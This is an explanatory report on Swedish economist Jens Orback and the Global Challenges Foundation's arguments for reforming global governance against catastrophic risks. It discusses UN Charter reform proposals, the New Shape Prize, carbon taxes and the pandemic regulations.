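# Jens Orback on catastrophic risks and the reform of global governance

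## Who Orback is and why he thinks existing institutions fall short

Jens Orback is a Swedish economist, former television journalist and former government minister. He argues that countries' common institutions are too weak to manage the dangers they now share, including climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and the military use of artificial intelligence. Much of his writing on this comes from his work at the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm, which he used to lead and now advises. His subject is global governance, meaning the rules, norms and bodies through which countries and others handle shared problems without a world government.

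Orback earned a degree in economics and began his career at the Swedish Ministry of Finance, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Organisation* page. He then became an anchor on Swedish Television before returning to politics, and was Minister for Democracy, Integration and Gender Equality from 2004 to 2006. Before joining the foundation, he was Secretary-General of the Olof Palme International Center, through which the Swedish labour movement supports democracy and human rights abroad. His articles are mostly about who decides and who pays, and he is not a climate scientist or an arms-control specialist.

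The public record gives only rough dates for Orback's time as executive director of the Global Challenges Foundation. Carin Ism still held the post in May 2018, when Ism was master of ceremonies at the final of the foundation's competition for new models of global governance, according to *New Shape Forum, Stockholm*. Orback signed the foreword to the foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* (2021) as executive director, and the podcast listing for @Risk's *Global Catastrophic Risks with Jens Orback* (2022) gives him the same title in March 2022. By 5 March 2025 he had become strategic advisor, the title the foundation used in *Common Values to Defend* (2025), a notice about one of his newspaper articles.

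Anja Olin Pape became executive director of the Global Challenges Foundation on 1 July 2026. It is unclear whether Olin Pape directly succeeded Orback. The foundation's announcement, *Anja Olin Pape appointed new Executive Director of GCF* (2026), does not name a predecessor. In *Anja Olin Pape on Her New Role as Head of Programmes*, Day (2025) interviewed Olin Pape about becoming Head of Programmes in May 2025. At the start of June 2026, the staff list on the foundation's *Organisation* page still showed Olin Pape in that role and Jan Andersson as chair of the board, but included no executive director. It is also unclear who ran the foundation from day to day between Orback's change of role and that summer. Orback stayed on, and in September 2026 he was both strategic advisor and an adjunct member of the board.

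László Szombatfalvy (1927–2022), a Swedish financial analyst and author, founded the organisation in 2012 to improve how the world governs risks that threaten all of humanity. It has described the gravest of these risks in its reports ever since, as Orback (2026) notes in *Forward*, his introduction to the latest one.

The foundation defined its two central terms in UNA-UK's *Dealing with the risk gap* (2019), a magazine article published by a British association that supports the United Nations. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would kill more than 10 percent of humanity (over 800 million of the 8 billion people alive) or do damage on a similar scale. The risk gap is the difference between the dangers that countries share and the ability of their common institutions to manage them. The foundation argues that this gap has grown because countries have come to depend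 on one another faster than their institutions have developed. The article has no byline and its writer uses "we" for the foundation, so this report attributes the definitions to the foundation, though Orback's signed work expresses similar views.

### Why a small chance of disaster matters

Orback (2022) makes his own case most fully in *Global challenges demand global multistakeholder solutions*, an April 2022 article for the Swedish online magazine Opulens. He starts from a standard equation in which the size of a risk is the potential damage multiplied by the probability that it occurs. A 1 percent chance of an event that kills 10 percent of 8 billion people, or 800 million, therefore carries an expected toll of 8 million deaths. In expectation, that is as bad as a disaster certain to kill 8 million people, which no government would ignore.

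Orback puts no figures into the equation himself. He claims that neither uncertainty nor an apparently low probability excuses governments from attending to a sufficiently large loss. Even if an estimate of the probability were wrong by a factor of fifty, the risk could still deserve cabinet-level attention. The expected toll would be 800,000 if the true probability were a tenth of a percent, and 40 million if it were 5 percent.

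Orback is less precise about what kind of catastrophe he means. His article opens with a disaster from which humanity never recovers, but his precedents are pandemics that killed more than a tenth of the world's population, and humanity recovered from those. In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, a survey written for the foundation, Rhodes and Kemp (2024) use "global catastrophic risk" for the plausible loss of a tenth of the population or more, and "existential risk" for extinction or a drastic and permanent curtailment of progress. The 8 million in the example counts only people who die in the event. Also counting the generations that would never be born after an extinction would give a far larger number, but that requires an ethical premise that Orback does not argue for and his case does not need.

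The equation measures the danger, but the value of a new institution depends on how much of that danger it would remove. In the example, a global body that cut the probability from 1 percent to 0.9 percent would prevent 800,000 expected deaths, which would justify a very large budget. A body that had no effect on the probability would prevent none, and a badly designed one might raise it. The first part of Orback's argument therefore gives governments a reason to look hard for remedies, but it doesn't support any particular remedy.

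### Shared dangers and unshared bills

Orback then observes that these dangers cross borders, citing Covid-19, greenhouse gases and weapons of mass destruction. He also wrote that "risk does not respect borders" in his foreword to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2022* (2023), where he called for new forms of global governance. His point about borders is hard to dispute as a statement about who would suffer, since even a nuclear war between two countries could affect everyone. Rhodes and Kemp describe how a large enough nuclear exchange would cause a "nuclear winter", in which harvests would collapse across the world and famine would follow, even in countries that never had nuclear weapons.

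But a risk can threaten every country while only a few countries or institutions have the means to prevent it. Rhodes and Kemp give bilateral agreements unusual space in their chapter on nuclear weapons because these agreements, chiefly between the United States and Russia, have mattered so much in managing that risk. Asteroids are an even clearer example. A large impact would threaten every country, but scientists and engineers in national space agencies and research institutes do most of the work of finding and tracking asteroids, and NASA's funding is especially important. The formal rules are minimal, but Rhodes and Kemp judge that the arrangement seems to work well for detection and prevention, though they warn that it could suffer if a major partner withdrew.

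Orback writes that countries fail to prevent threats they all share because, although everyone can benefit from a common policy, some parties do not see a large benefit to themselves or are unwilling to pay for it.

A small example shows how the unwillingness works. Suppose ten states can each pay 3 towards a protective measure, and every payment gives all ten, including the payer, a benefit of 1. If all ten pay, each receives 10 and spends 3, for a net gain of 7. If one state holds back while the other nine pay, it receives 9 and spends nothing, so it gains 9. If only one state pays, it receives 1 and spends 3, so it loses 2. Whatever the others do, a state is better off by 2 if it does not pay. All ten can work this out, so none pays and each gains 0 instead of 7, even though no state is ignorant or malicious.

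The result depends on how much a payment costs and how much of its benefit returns to the payer. If a payment cost 0.5 and still returned 1 to the payer, every state would pay voluntarily. Asteroid tracking may be close to that case for a rich country with a space programme. Cutting emissions is presumably closer to the original case, since most of the benefit of any country's cuts goes to other countries.

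Orback's remark that parties value the benefits differently points to another difficulty that the example with ten identical states leaves out. If one of the ten values each payment at only 0.2, it receives 2 for an outlay of 3 even when everybody pays. It loses 1, so it would have good reason to resist being forced to pay. The other nine still gain 7 each, 63 in all, and could easily compensate it. The missing institution here is one that can arrange this side payment, rather than one that can punish.

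Even states that are all alike can cooperate without compulsion, because they deal with each other year after year. If each of the ten pays only as long as the others do, a state that stops paying gains 2 in the first year but loses 7 in every later year, once the arrangement has collapsed. A government that cares about the future would keep paying. But this works only if states can see who has stopped paying and governments look far enough ahead to care about the later losses. Both conditions are hard to meet for protection against rare catastrophes, because the benefit is a disaster that doesn't happen, perhaps decades from now.

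### Institutions that cannot compel

Most of the bodies that might solve the problem are multilateral, meaning that many governments must agree and each can normally refuse. A supranational body could bind a state that disagreed. Orback writes that true supranationalism is still rare, and that governments set up most of today's multilateral institutions after the Second World War without the present threats in mind. He considers the European Union the most advanced project of political integration, but it is regional, and its member governments decide its direction.

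He gives three examples of the weakness as of 2022. The World Health Organization (WHO) encouraged countries to assess and report how ready their health systems were for an outbreak, but could not sanction those that didn't. Negotiations at the World Trade Organization (WTO) had stalled, and its members were making bilateral or regional deals instead. UN bodies depended on contributions that member states had earmarked for particular purposes, which distorted what those bodies did. For example, an agency cannot move money that donors have tied to one disease when a different one breaks out.

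These are three different faults, and only the WHO example clearly shows a lack of power to compel governments. Orback describes the WTO's problem as governments failing to agree on new rules, and trade is only distantly related to mass death. Earmarking shows that funders also influence what an institution does. Even in the WHO example, sanctions might solve only part of the problem. Rhodes and Kemp cite the Global Health Security Index, an assessment of countries' readiness for epidemics. Before Covid-19, it found that no country was fully prepared and that most had set aside no national money to fill the gaps they knew about, which fits Orback's picture of governments reluctant to pay. But it also found that most countries lacked basic health-system capacities, and sanctions would not help a government that lacks the means to pay.

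Rhodes and Kemp's survey is the broadest evidence on Orback's diagnosis, but it is not independent support. The two were researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and they wrote it for the foundation, taking most of their categories from the foundation's 2018 risk report. The survey dates from 2019, before Covid-19, although an anthology reprinted it in 2024. Its pages on AI are the most out of date. Much of the detail is easy to check, however, and some of it fits poorly with the foundation's case.

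Rhodes and Kemp agree with Orback on the main point. Plenty of international law covers climate change and nuclear weapons, but the institutions often lack clear means of enforcing it. There is almost none on other dangers. Rhodes and Kemp found no explicit international rules for solar geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), no global organisation charged with managing volcanic risk, and no direct international law on developing AI with roughly human-level abilities. They also found no central body with the power to foresee global catastrophic risks or coordinate the response.

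Their account of the two weapons conventions shows how much institutions with similar purposes can differ. The organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons employs about 500 people, has an annual budget of around €70 million, and carries out inspections. The ban on biological weapons had a support unit of three people and no inspections, because negotiations over a verification system had failed in the early 2000s. If states contribute their share only while they can see others contributing, the biological convention gives them very little evidence that others are.

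This comparison also suggests that the institutions' age is not the problem. Institutions designed for today's threats can have the same defect as those of 1945, because the same governments design them. Governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015 specifically to address climate change. Yet by Rhodes and Kemp's reading, the only binding duty it added to the earlier climate convention is to submit a pledge every five years, and each country chooses what to pledge.

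The best counterexample is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries have cut their use of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Rhodes and Kemp report that the ozone hole has begun to shrink, and they credit this largely to the treaty's enforcement mechanism and its restrictions on trading those chemicals with countries outside it. In the ten-state example, this would mean that a state staying out lost more than the 2 it saved by not paying. The members imposed this penalty themselves, through trade, without a world authority. That is encouraging for anyone who wants enforceable shared rules, but it weakens the argument that a cost-sharing problem calls for a supranational body. Fossil fuels are a harder case, since whole economies depend on them far more than they ever did on refrigerants and aerosol propellants.

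Rhodes and Kemp's own proposals are modest, and none requires a body that can overrule governments. They want research on how risks and their drivers interact, better foresight and coordination inside the UN, and work on "tail risk treaties", which would step up action quickly when early warnings of catastrophic change appear. They also warn that existing organisations are already short of money and that poorer countries struggle to take part in so many forums. On this evidence, adding another institution could widen the risk gap.

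Orback concedes that UN reform has stalled because the great powers look after their short-term national interests, which makes reform from above difficult. He also considers decision-making that brings in companies and civil society, with or without governments. The example of the ten states shows why this obstacle is hard to remove. A fine of more than 2 would make it worthwhile for every state to pay, but someone has to impose it. Every state gains if a powerful country is successfully punished, but the state that does the punishing bears the losses, so each would rather another did it. Enforcement therefore runs into the same problem that the fine was meant to solve. Under the UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto its substantive decisions, so the body with the strongest enforcement powers cannot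 use them against those five. Climate negotiators met a milder form of the same obstacle. According to Rhodes and Kemp, they weakened the structure of the Paris Agreement so that the United States could join through an executive agreement, without a Senate vote.

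## 2016–2020: the call for a UN that can make binding decisions

The veto stops the UN from compelling the states whose cooperation matters most. In November 2016, the Global Challenges Foundation offered 5 million dollars for new models of global decision-making. "We're trying to solve today's problems with yesterday's tools," its founder, Szombatfalvy, said in THISDAY's *Reshape Global Cooperation to Tackle Risks to Humanity, Foundation Urges* (2016).

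### The New Shape Prize

Anyone could enter the competition, alone or as a group, a company or a university. At the launch the Global Challenges Foundation stressed that it wanted decision-making structures through which countries could tackle all the dangers, rather than a scheme for dealing with any single one. The rules set out in AlphaGamma's *The Global Challenges Prize 2017* allowed entrants up to 1,000 words for an abstract, 5,500 for a description of the model and 2,750 to argue that it met seven criteria.

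Decisions had to serve all of humankind and respect people's equal value. The system had to reach them without crippling delays, make sure they took effect, and be funded fairly. It also had to keep disputes from turning into wars, allow for its own revision, hold decision-makers to account, and be able to stop abuses of power. Countries also had to be able to put the model into practice within the foreseeable future, so it had to be acceptable to major states. The best-known winner had the most trouble with this last condition.

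The foundation received 2,702 entries from 122 countries. Selection panels cut them to 14 finalists, who presented their ideas in Stockholm in May 2018 to a jury chaired by Maria Ivanova, a professor of global governance. The jury chose three, and the foundation paid 600,000 dollars for each. The total was 1.8 million dollars, although the rules had promised to distribute all 5 million and award at least 1 million for the best entry or entries. Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for a world parliament, noted the difference in its account of the final but did not explain it.

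Augusto Lopez-Claros, Arthur Dahl and Maja Groff won with a plan to rewrite the UN Charter. Natalie Samarasinghe, then executive director of UNA-UK, proposed adding businesses, non-governmental organisations and young people's representatives to decision-making bodies throughout the UN. Soushiant Zanganehpour, an entrepreneur, wanted to use AI and other technologies to decentralise global governance and let citizens deliberate on it directly.

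Orback became director only after the competition had ended and the prize had been awarded; Carin Ism was still director at the final. His involvement began with what the foundation did with the winning ideas afterwards.

### A legislature, an executive, courts and an army

Lopez-Claros is an economist who worked at the World Bank, Dahl is a retired UN environment official and Groff is an international lawyer. Their 2018 entry was *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century* (Lopez-Claros, Groff and Dahl 2018). In January 2019 they reworked it under the same title, in a format the foundation had chosen, to focus on catastrophic risks (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff 2019). The two versions differ on details, but both would give the UN something like the three branches of a national government.

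The General Assembly would be the legislature. Each member state now has one vote there, and the Assembly can mostly only make recommendations. Under the plan it could pass laws that bind every member, at first only about peace, security and the global environment. In the 2018 version it would have 758 representatives, with 40 for each of the three most populous countries and one for each of the 40 smallest. National legislatures would choose the representatives to begin with, and after 16 years voters would elect them all.

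A second chamber would advise the General Assembly. In 2018 the authors wanted its members to be civil society advocates, each representing a cause such as human rights rather than a country. By 2019 they had turned it into a World Parliamentary Assembly of 579 members, with seats allocated by population, national income and UN membership, and had moved civil society to a separate advisory body. They thought that about 30 states could establish the parliament by treaty, without amending the UN Charter. It could eventually join the General Assembly in a two-chamber world legislature.

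An Executive Council of 24 members would replace the Security Council and carry out the Assembly's decisions. No member would have a veto. An important decision would need 16 votes, including a majority of the eight members with the largest populations and a majority of the other 16. Any nine members, eight of the smaller 16 or four of the largest eight could block a decision, whereas one permanent member can do so now. The 2019 version also gives each seat a weighted vote but does not explain how the weights fit with a rule that counts seats.

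The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles disputes between states, can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. The authors would make the jurisdiction of both the ICJ and the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals, compulsory for all UN members. By their count, only 71 states had accepted the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction in 2018.

A UN force of 500,000 to 1,000,000 professional volunteers, with a larger reserve, would back up the courts. The authors put the cost of 800,000 troops at about 70 billion dollars a year. In 2019 they suggested that each member contribute 0.1 percent of its national income to pay for the new UN, which would have raised 79.8 billion. The force alone would use up most of that, although it is well above the 48 billion that the UN system received from all sources in 2015. Keeping the UN's other work at its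 2015 level would bring the required contribution to nearly 0.14 percent. This is still small next to the roughly 2 percent of world output that governments spent on their armed forces, so money is probably not the plan's main difficulty. The authors also hoped to raise 600 billion a year from a 0.05 percent tax on currency trades, but it would raise that much only if traders did not trade less because of it.

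### A state that refuses to cut emissions

Abhijit Banerjee, an MIT economist who had no part in the competition, complained in WNYC's *Win $1 Million For Your Bright Idea To Fix The World* (2017) that countries "get away with whatever they want to do". The piece gave the example that the UN could do nothing if the United States left the Paris Agreement on greenhouse gas emissions.

Lopez-Claros and colleagues do not follow such a case from start to finish, but their provisions would apply roughly as follows. Scientists would determine a safe limit for greenhouse gas concentrations, and governments would negotiate each country's allocation within that limit. The Assembly could then make the allocations law, which would bind the country even if all its representatives had voted against it. The Executive Council would oversee how the law was working. If the country broke the law and mediation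 failed, the Assembly or the council could take the matter to the ICJ without the country's consent. If the country ignored the court's judgment, the Assembly could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, the UN force could act to secure compliance.

These sanctions would serve the same purpose as the fine in the earlier example of ten states. The plan also partly settles who would impose the fine. Members would share the burden of enforcement through a common budget and a common force, so no single state would have to bear it for the others. Each member would still lose some trade by applying sanctions, and might be tempted to apply them half-heartedly.

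For some particularly sensitive decisions, the 2018 version requires the support of two-thirds of the representatives of the 19 most populous countries. Those countries would hold 330 seats, of which China, India and the United States would have 120. These three countries, the largest emitters of greenhouse gases, could therefore block such a decision if they voted together.

It is also hard to imagine a military operation to close another country's coal plants, especially against a nuclear power. In response, the authors proposed general disarmament. States would keep only the weapons they needed for internal order, and the UN force would become stronger than any national army. But they expected the force to take ten years to reach full strength, and disposing of some nuclear weapons to take decades. Until then, the threat of force would be credible mainly against weaker states.

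The plan would go further than the trade penalties of the Montreal Protocol by letting a majority set rules for a state that never agreed to them. This power could matter a great deal for a danger that one holdout state can cause alone, such as an engineered pandemic. It is worth less for climate change, where partial cooperation still helps.

### How far Orback endorsed the plan

After the final, the foundation supported further work on the prize ideas. It chose five groups to refine them, according to *Global Challenges Foundation*, a page by Common Home of Humanity, one of the groups. The foundation's main public statement on the Lopez-Claros plan is in its 2019 article for UNA-UK, where it also defined the risk gap. In the article, the foundation summarizes the plan in five points, calls it "radical" and invites readers to comment. It also raises open questions, including where reform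 might win support and who could start it, but it does not urge governments to adopt the new Charter.

Even if Orback wrote all of this unsigned article, it would show that he supports the search for stronger institutions and thinks this plan should be considered, but not that he endorses it. The article also summarizes the plan imprecisely. In its version, the second chamber enacts laws, whereas Lopez-Claros and colleagues give that power to the General Assembly and make the second chamber advisory at first.

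In his signed article of 2022, Orback shares the complaint that existing bodies cannot compel states, but he proposes a somewhat different remedy. His title calls it "multistakeholder", meaning decision-making that includes companies, civil society and researchers. This is closer to Samarasinghe's entry than to a world legislature with its own army.

The authors expanded the plan into a book for Cambridge University Press, and in May 2026 Lopez-Claros directed the Global Governance Forum's *A Second United Nations Charter*, a proposed text for a new Charter. The plan is still a proposal ten years after the launch of the prize.

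### Who would have to agree

To amend the Charter, two-thirds of the UN's members, or 129 of 193, must vote for the change in the General Assembly. Two-thirds must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Any one of the five can therefore block an amendment that the other 192 members want, including one that would abolish the veto.

Lopez-Claros and colleagues want to abolish the Security Council, but even much smaller changes have stalled. The Carnegie Endowment's *UN Security Council Reform* (2023) calls the obstacles to reform "daunting", because governments disagree about how large the council should be and whether new permanent members should have a veto. It is also uncertain whether a larger council would work any better.

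They reply that the permanent members have ratified amendments before, as in 1965, when the Security Council grew from 11 to 15 members, though that change left their vetoes intact. They also suggest first amending the amendment rules so that the five no longer have to agree, but this doesn't help, because that amendment would need the five's agreement too. Finally, they suggest that a large majority of governments could change the rules informally, through practice, though the five would have no obligation to accept the result.

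Their most serious alternative is to leave the Charter alone and, as governments did with the International Criminal Court, found a new organisation without the states that refuse to join. They hope that isolating one or two permanent members would eventually bring those states to negotiate. But the court can prosecute many crimes without the help of the United States, Russia or China, while an organisation meant to control nuclear weapons and emissions would be missing the states that have most of both. Its members could put pressure on outsiders through trade, but it would then resemble the Montreal Protocol much more than a world legislature.

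The authors also argue that a crisis can make possible what once seemed impossible. Nobody in 1938 would have believed in a European Union, yet six countries founded its forerunner in 1951. But in this case the crisis may be the very catastrophe that the new institutions are supposed to prevent. In *The urgent need to reform global governance*, a February 2020 blog post, Dahl concedes that most people would call UN reform hopelessly unrealistic, and hopes that it will not take something worse than the world wars to bring it about. Dahl expects the public to press for reform first and governments to follow.

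The competition required entrants to propose something acceptable to major states, but in 2019 Lopez-Claros and colleagues wrote that the major military powers "show, and have long shown, no appetite" for a UN force and disarmament. The jury evidently valued other things in the plan more highly.

A better defence of working on a plan that will probably fail is that its expected value can still be high. Suppose the plan had a one in a thousand chance of adoption and would then prevent 800,000 expected deaths, like the global body in the earlier example. Its expected value would be 800 lives, which is a great deal for 1.8 million dollars in prizes. But one in a thousand is a guess, and if the chance were one in a million, the expected value would be less than one life.

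Some specialists would rather work with the Charter as it is. Columbia SIPA's *Making the United Nations Security Council More Effective* proposes that the ten elected members use their votes together. The council needs nine votes out of 15 to act, so seven elected members can block a decision just as a permanent member can. They could also insist on an existing rule that parties to a dispute abstain from certain votes about it. These steps need no amendment, but they would not let the council act against a permanent member's wishes in the gravest cases, which is the power Lopez-Claros and colleagues want it to have.

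### Outvoted states and a powerful centre

Even if the great powers agreed, binding majority votes could impose a loss on the same state every year. In the ten-state example, this would be the state that benefits least, and the plan does not require the other nine to offer it compensation before they vote.

On consent, the authors answer that the Charter would list the Assembly's powers and leave everything else to states, and that elections would give the Assembly its own mandate. However, many UN members do not hold free elections. The authors acknowledge this difficulty when discussing the World Parliamentary Assembly, but leave it to a panel of experts. Until direct elections began, an authoritarian government could in practice pick its country's representatives, who would then help make law for democracies.

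Dahl's broader reply is that states have already largely lost their sovereignty. He argues that governments no longer control their economies, their environment or the information that reaches their citizens, and that effective international governance would best protect the autonomy they have left. This is partly true, particularly for small countries. But a government's inability to keep out a virus doesn't mean it has agreed to let other countries write its laws. Dahl gives states a good reason to cooperate, but they would still have to decide how much power to hand over.

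The danger of concentrated power is harder to answer, though Lopez-Claros and colleagues propose several safeguards. No country could supply more than 3 percent of the force, no base could lie in any of the eight most populous states, and the Assembly would vote on the military budget every year. A UN bill of rights would protect individuals, and a special chamber of the ICJ would interpret it. But the Assembly would elect the ICJ's judges from lists supplied by the Executive Council, so the two bodies the court was supposed to restrain would choose its members.

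National constitutions often contain similar arrangements, and many of them work. But when a national government fails, its opponents can flee abroad or find allies there. If one faction captured a world authority after every state had disarmed, nobody outside could resist it. The probability may be small, but by Orback's own argument that does not justify ignoring it. Anyone who uses this argument to support strong global institutions has to apply it to the risks those institutions create as well.

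### A private foundation and its critics

Some opponents object more to the plan's funder than to the plan itself. In *Scientific racism, malthusian elitism, and dangerous techno-utopian ideas*, Nordangård accuses the foundation of promoting a new world order on behalf of a wealthy elite and calls the winning plan a blueprint for that order. The essay shows that people make this charge, but it is not reliable evidence about the foundation's motives.

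A milder version of the objection, which doesn't assume hidden motives, is that one rich man's foundation set the question, wrote the criteria, paid the winners and supported the development of their ideas. Mats Andersson, the foundation's vice chairman, told WNYC that it was "agnostic" about the solution. But the criteria somewhat favoured institutions with real power, since an entry had to include a way to ensure that its decisions took effect and had to guarantee international security. On the other hand, two of the three winners proposed nothing like a world government, and the foundation published the finalists' entries for anyone to criticise.

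The money also affects how much weight to give to favourable opinions. The foundation supported Together First, a campaign by UNA-UK for better management of global catastrophic risks, timed for the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020. Samarasinghe, who ran UNA-UK, was one of the prizewinners. The campaign pressed for changes on climate, ecosystems, technology, pandemics, weapons of mass destruction and unforeseen risks, mostly by strengthening existing organisations, so its support for reform does not endorse the new Charter. Andreas Bummel, the director of Democracy Without Borders, was a semi-finalist in the competition and later contributed to the 2026 draft. The scholars quoted on the publisher's page for the authors' book, *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century*, praise it, but publishers choose such quotations to sell books. These people may well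 be right about the UN, but none of them is a disinterested judge of the plan.

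## 2020–2024: pandemic, war and reforms within the existing UN

In 2020 Orback still hoped for a UN that could make binding law. In his foreword to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020*, which he signed as executive director, he praised the "important work" of Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff on the UN Charter and said the foundation was supporting it. The foreword was warmer about their plan than the foundation's article of the year before, although he still did not ask governments to adopt it. Over the next four years he asked mostly for smaller changes, many of which governments could have made without amending the Charter.

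The foreword is mainly about COVID-19, which Orback treats as the best argument there has ever been for cooperation against catastrophic risks. He writes that no one is truly safe until everyone is protected, so vaccines and treatment had to reach every country. That is true as far as new variants go, but a country keeps most of the benefit of a dose it gives to its own people and gets much less from one it sends abroad, so rich countries vaccinated their own people first. Two years later, in the foreword to the Global Challenges Foundation's 2022 report, Orback wrote that the vaccines had helped many people in richer countries and called the inequality unacceptable.

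He also feared that the pandemic would push climate change off the agenda, and he announced a Climate Governance Commission to "kick-start progress" in the failing climate negotiations. The commission was to identify what blocked effective action and propose remedies. The Stimson Center's *Climate Governance Commission* lists global carbon pricing and a Global Environmental Agency among its subjects. According to the International Environment Forum, the commission's co-chairs were Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, María Fernanda Espinosa, a former president of the UN General Assembly, and the climate scientist Johan Rockström.

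The Climate Governance Commission makes its own recommendations, but its support for the foundation's views is not independent. The Villars Institute's *Reshaping Global Governance to Protect Our Planet* describes the commission as an initiative of the foundation, and Rockström sits on the foundation's board. In its main report, *Governing Our Planetary Emergency* (2023), the commission thanks the foundation for its support. The commission then sent recommendations to the governments negotiating the Pact for the Future, the UN reform agreement that member states adopted in September 2024.

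### Companies and civil society at the table

In his April 2022 article for Opulens, Orback suggested the multistakeholder model, in which companies and civil society help to decide, as a way around governments that block reform. He wrote that some researchers think this model mobilises more commitment and resources than traditional diplomacy. Participants also represent their functions rather than their nations, which is supposed to make them more pragmatic.

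He then raises the main objections himself, asking who these participants answer to, whether special interests could take over, and whether inequality could grow. "We do not know the answers to these questions yet," he writes.

The doubts are serious, because voters cannot remove an oil company's delegate as they can a minister. A body that deals with fossil fuels needs the knowledge of oil companies, which also have the most to lose from its decisions.

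The International Labour Organization (ILO) has given employers and workers votes alongside governments since 1919, so the idea is less novel than Orback suggests when he writes that such developments seemed unthinkable 20 or 30 years ago. Each country sends four delegates: two from the government, one from employers and one from workers. The employer and worker delegates answer to organisations with their own members. But ILO conventions bind only the states that ratify them, so governments can still refuse the rules, even if adding companies and unions may make them better.

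### Whether the war in Ukraine was an opening

Governments founded the UN at San Francisco in 1945, at the end of a world war. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, some diplomats wondered whether another such moment had come. Richard Gowan, who followed the UN for the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, thought not. In a lecture that May, published as *The Ukraine War and UN Reform* (2022), he argued that wars between superpowers can remake the international system, while lesser crises bring technical changes or none. The Iraq war of 2003 led to much talk of Charter reform, which the United States, China and Russia blocked. The reforms that survived were a Human Rights Council, a Peacebuilding Commission and a new doctrine on protecting civilians.

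Gowan gave three reasons for expecting the same outcome from the war in Ukraine. The Security Council was still working on other crises and had just agreed new mandates for Afghanistan and Somalia. Many countries outside Europe saw the war as a regional matter, and China was in a conservative mood. Gowan considered it almost impossible that the five permanent members would accept real limits on their vetoes, but saw room for better ways of coping with economic shocks from wars and pandemics.

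Gowan was right about the veto. No Charter amendment has followed, and in October 2026 CIVICUS's *UN* (2026), an analysis by an alliance of civil society groups, described candidates for UN Secretary-General playing down human rights so that powerful states would not block them. But the Charter rarely changes, so predicting that it would stay the same was a safe forecast. Gowan's account of where change was possible is more useful. He now advises the foundation and wrote an essay for its 2024 report, but he gave the lecture earlier, and its conclusion did not suit an organisation that had paid for plans to rewrite the Charter.

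Jamal Benomar, who worked at the UN for 25 years, was more concerned with the UN's leadership. Around the time of the 2024 summit, he wrote that UN staff in the world's trouble spots deserved recognition, but also "greater leadership and vision". A skilful Secretary-General can probably find agreements that governments would otherwise miss. But the Security Council nominates the Secretary-General, and any permanent member can veto a candidate, so the states that a Secretary-General most needs to be firm with can block a firm candidate.

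### The proposals of December 2022

Orback gave his fullest list of practical reforms in *Global Risks in 2022*, a 2022 opinion article for the international news agency IPS. He wrote that there was no magic solution, but that governments could speed up many existing proposals. He backed Rockström's proposal for an international consortium of scientists to study how risks interact, and five others.

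*Our Common Agenda*, a 2021 report by Secretary-General António Guterres, proposed the Emergency Platform. A major crisis, such as the use of a nuclear weapon, would trigger it. Leaders of governments, UN agencies and financial institutions would then meet to coordinate the response, and disperse afterwards. Gowan compared it to the G20, whose leaders first met to deal with the 2008 financial crisis, and liked that it required no new permanent body.

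In Orback's equation, the platform would reduce the damage rather than the probability, which can be just as valuable. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent and a better response cuts the deaths from 800 million to 720 million, the response prevents 800,000 expected deaths, as many as cutting the chance to 0.9 percent would. But it is hard to know how much coordination would achieve after a nuclear war.

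Governments did not create the platform. In the Pact, they only asked the UN to "consider approaches" to complex global shocks, within its existing authority. The UN's progress page, *Action 54(a)*, says that by mid-2025 officials had set up an internal task team and written a short paper, and that they planned to consult governments at the end of that year. Gowan was right about where reform was possible, but even there governments agreed to much less than was proposed.

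Orback also wanted to revive the Trusteeship Council, which once supervised territories on their way to self-government and stopped work in 1994 when the last of them, Palau, became independent. Guterres had suggested turning it into a multistakeholder body that would look after the global commons, such as the atmosphere and the high seas, for future generations. The idea is appealing because the council already exists, but the Charter gives it authority only over trust territories, so a new task would probably require an amendment. The Pact does not revive the council. Governments instead attached a Declaration on Future Generations, which expresses a similar concern but does not make any institution responsible for it.

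The carbon tax was the most ambitious item. A tax of 50 dollars a tonne would give a factory a reason to cut any emissions it can avoid for less than 50 dollars a tonne and pay the tax on the rest. This is why economists tend to like it, and Orback cites the International Monetary Fund's conclusion that it would be the most powerful and efficient way to cut fossil fuel emissions. In a press release, Global Challenges Foundation's *The Global Catastrophic Risks Report 2022* (2022), he favoured both a global tax and a minimum rate for national ones. A common minimum, if countries agreed to it, would stop them from undercutting each other, which is the difficulty in the ten-state example.

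Orback wanted the proceeds of the carbon tax to go to the communities that climate change hurts most. This is fair, since many of them emitted little, but it makes the tax harder to pass because voters in rich countries would see much of their money go abroad. He pointed to Canada as evidence that governments can introduce such a tax gradually and sensitively. Canada returned most of the money to its own households, but the consumer charge still became so unpopular that the government ended it in April 2025, while keeping a carbon price for industry. The example now counts against his claim that such a tax is politically feasible, though it doesn't weaken the economic case for one.

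In the climate section of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024), governments called for a transition away from fossil fuels, to which each country would contribute in a "nationally determined manner". They left out a carbon tax.

### Health rules and nuclear plants

On pandemics, Orback followed David Heymann, an epidemiologist who wrote for the foundation's reports. He called for a stronger enforcement mechanism in the International Health Regulations, which oblige governments to report dangerous outbreaks, and for a separate pandemic treaty.

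The regulations have to overcome a disincentive to report outbreaks. A government that reports one quickly helps other countries, but they may respond by closing their borders to its citizens, as happened to South Africa after its scientists identified the Omicron variant in November 2021. Penalties for failing to report would help, but so would compensation for countries that report early, and governments would accept compensation willingly.

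Governments amended the regulations in June 2024. They added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to help countries carry out the rules, but no sanctions. The amendments took effect in September 2025, without the United States, which had rejected them. In May 2025 the WHO's members also adopted a pandemic agreement, after a committee vote of 124 to 0 with 11 abstentions. The agreement rules out any WHO power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination. Governments postponed the hardest question, which was how to share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines companies make from them. They agreed that no country could sign the agreement until they had settled this question in an annex.

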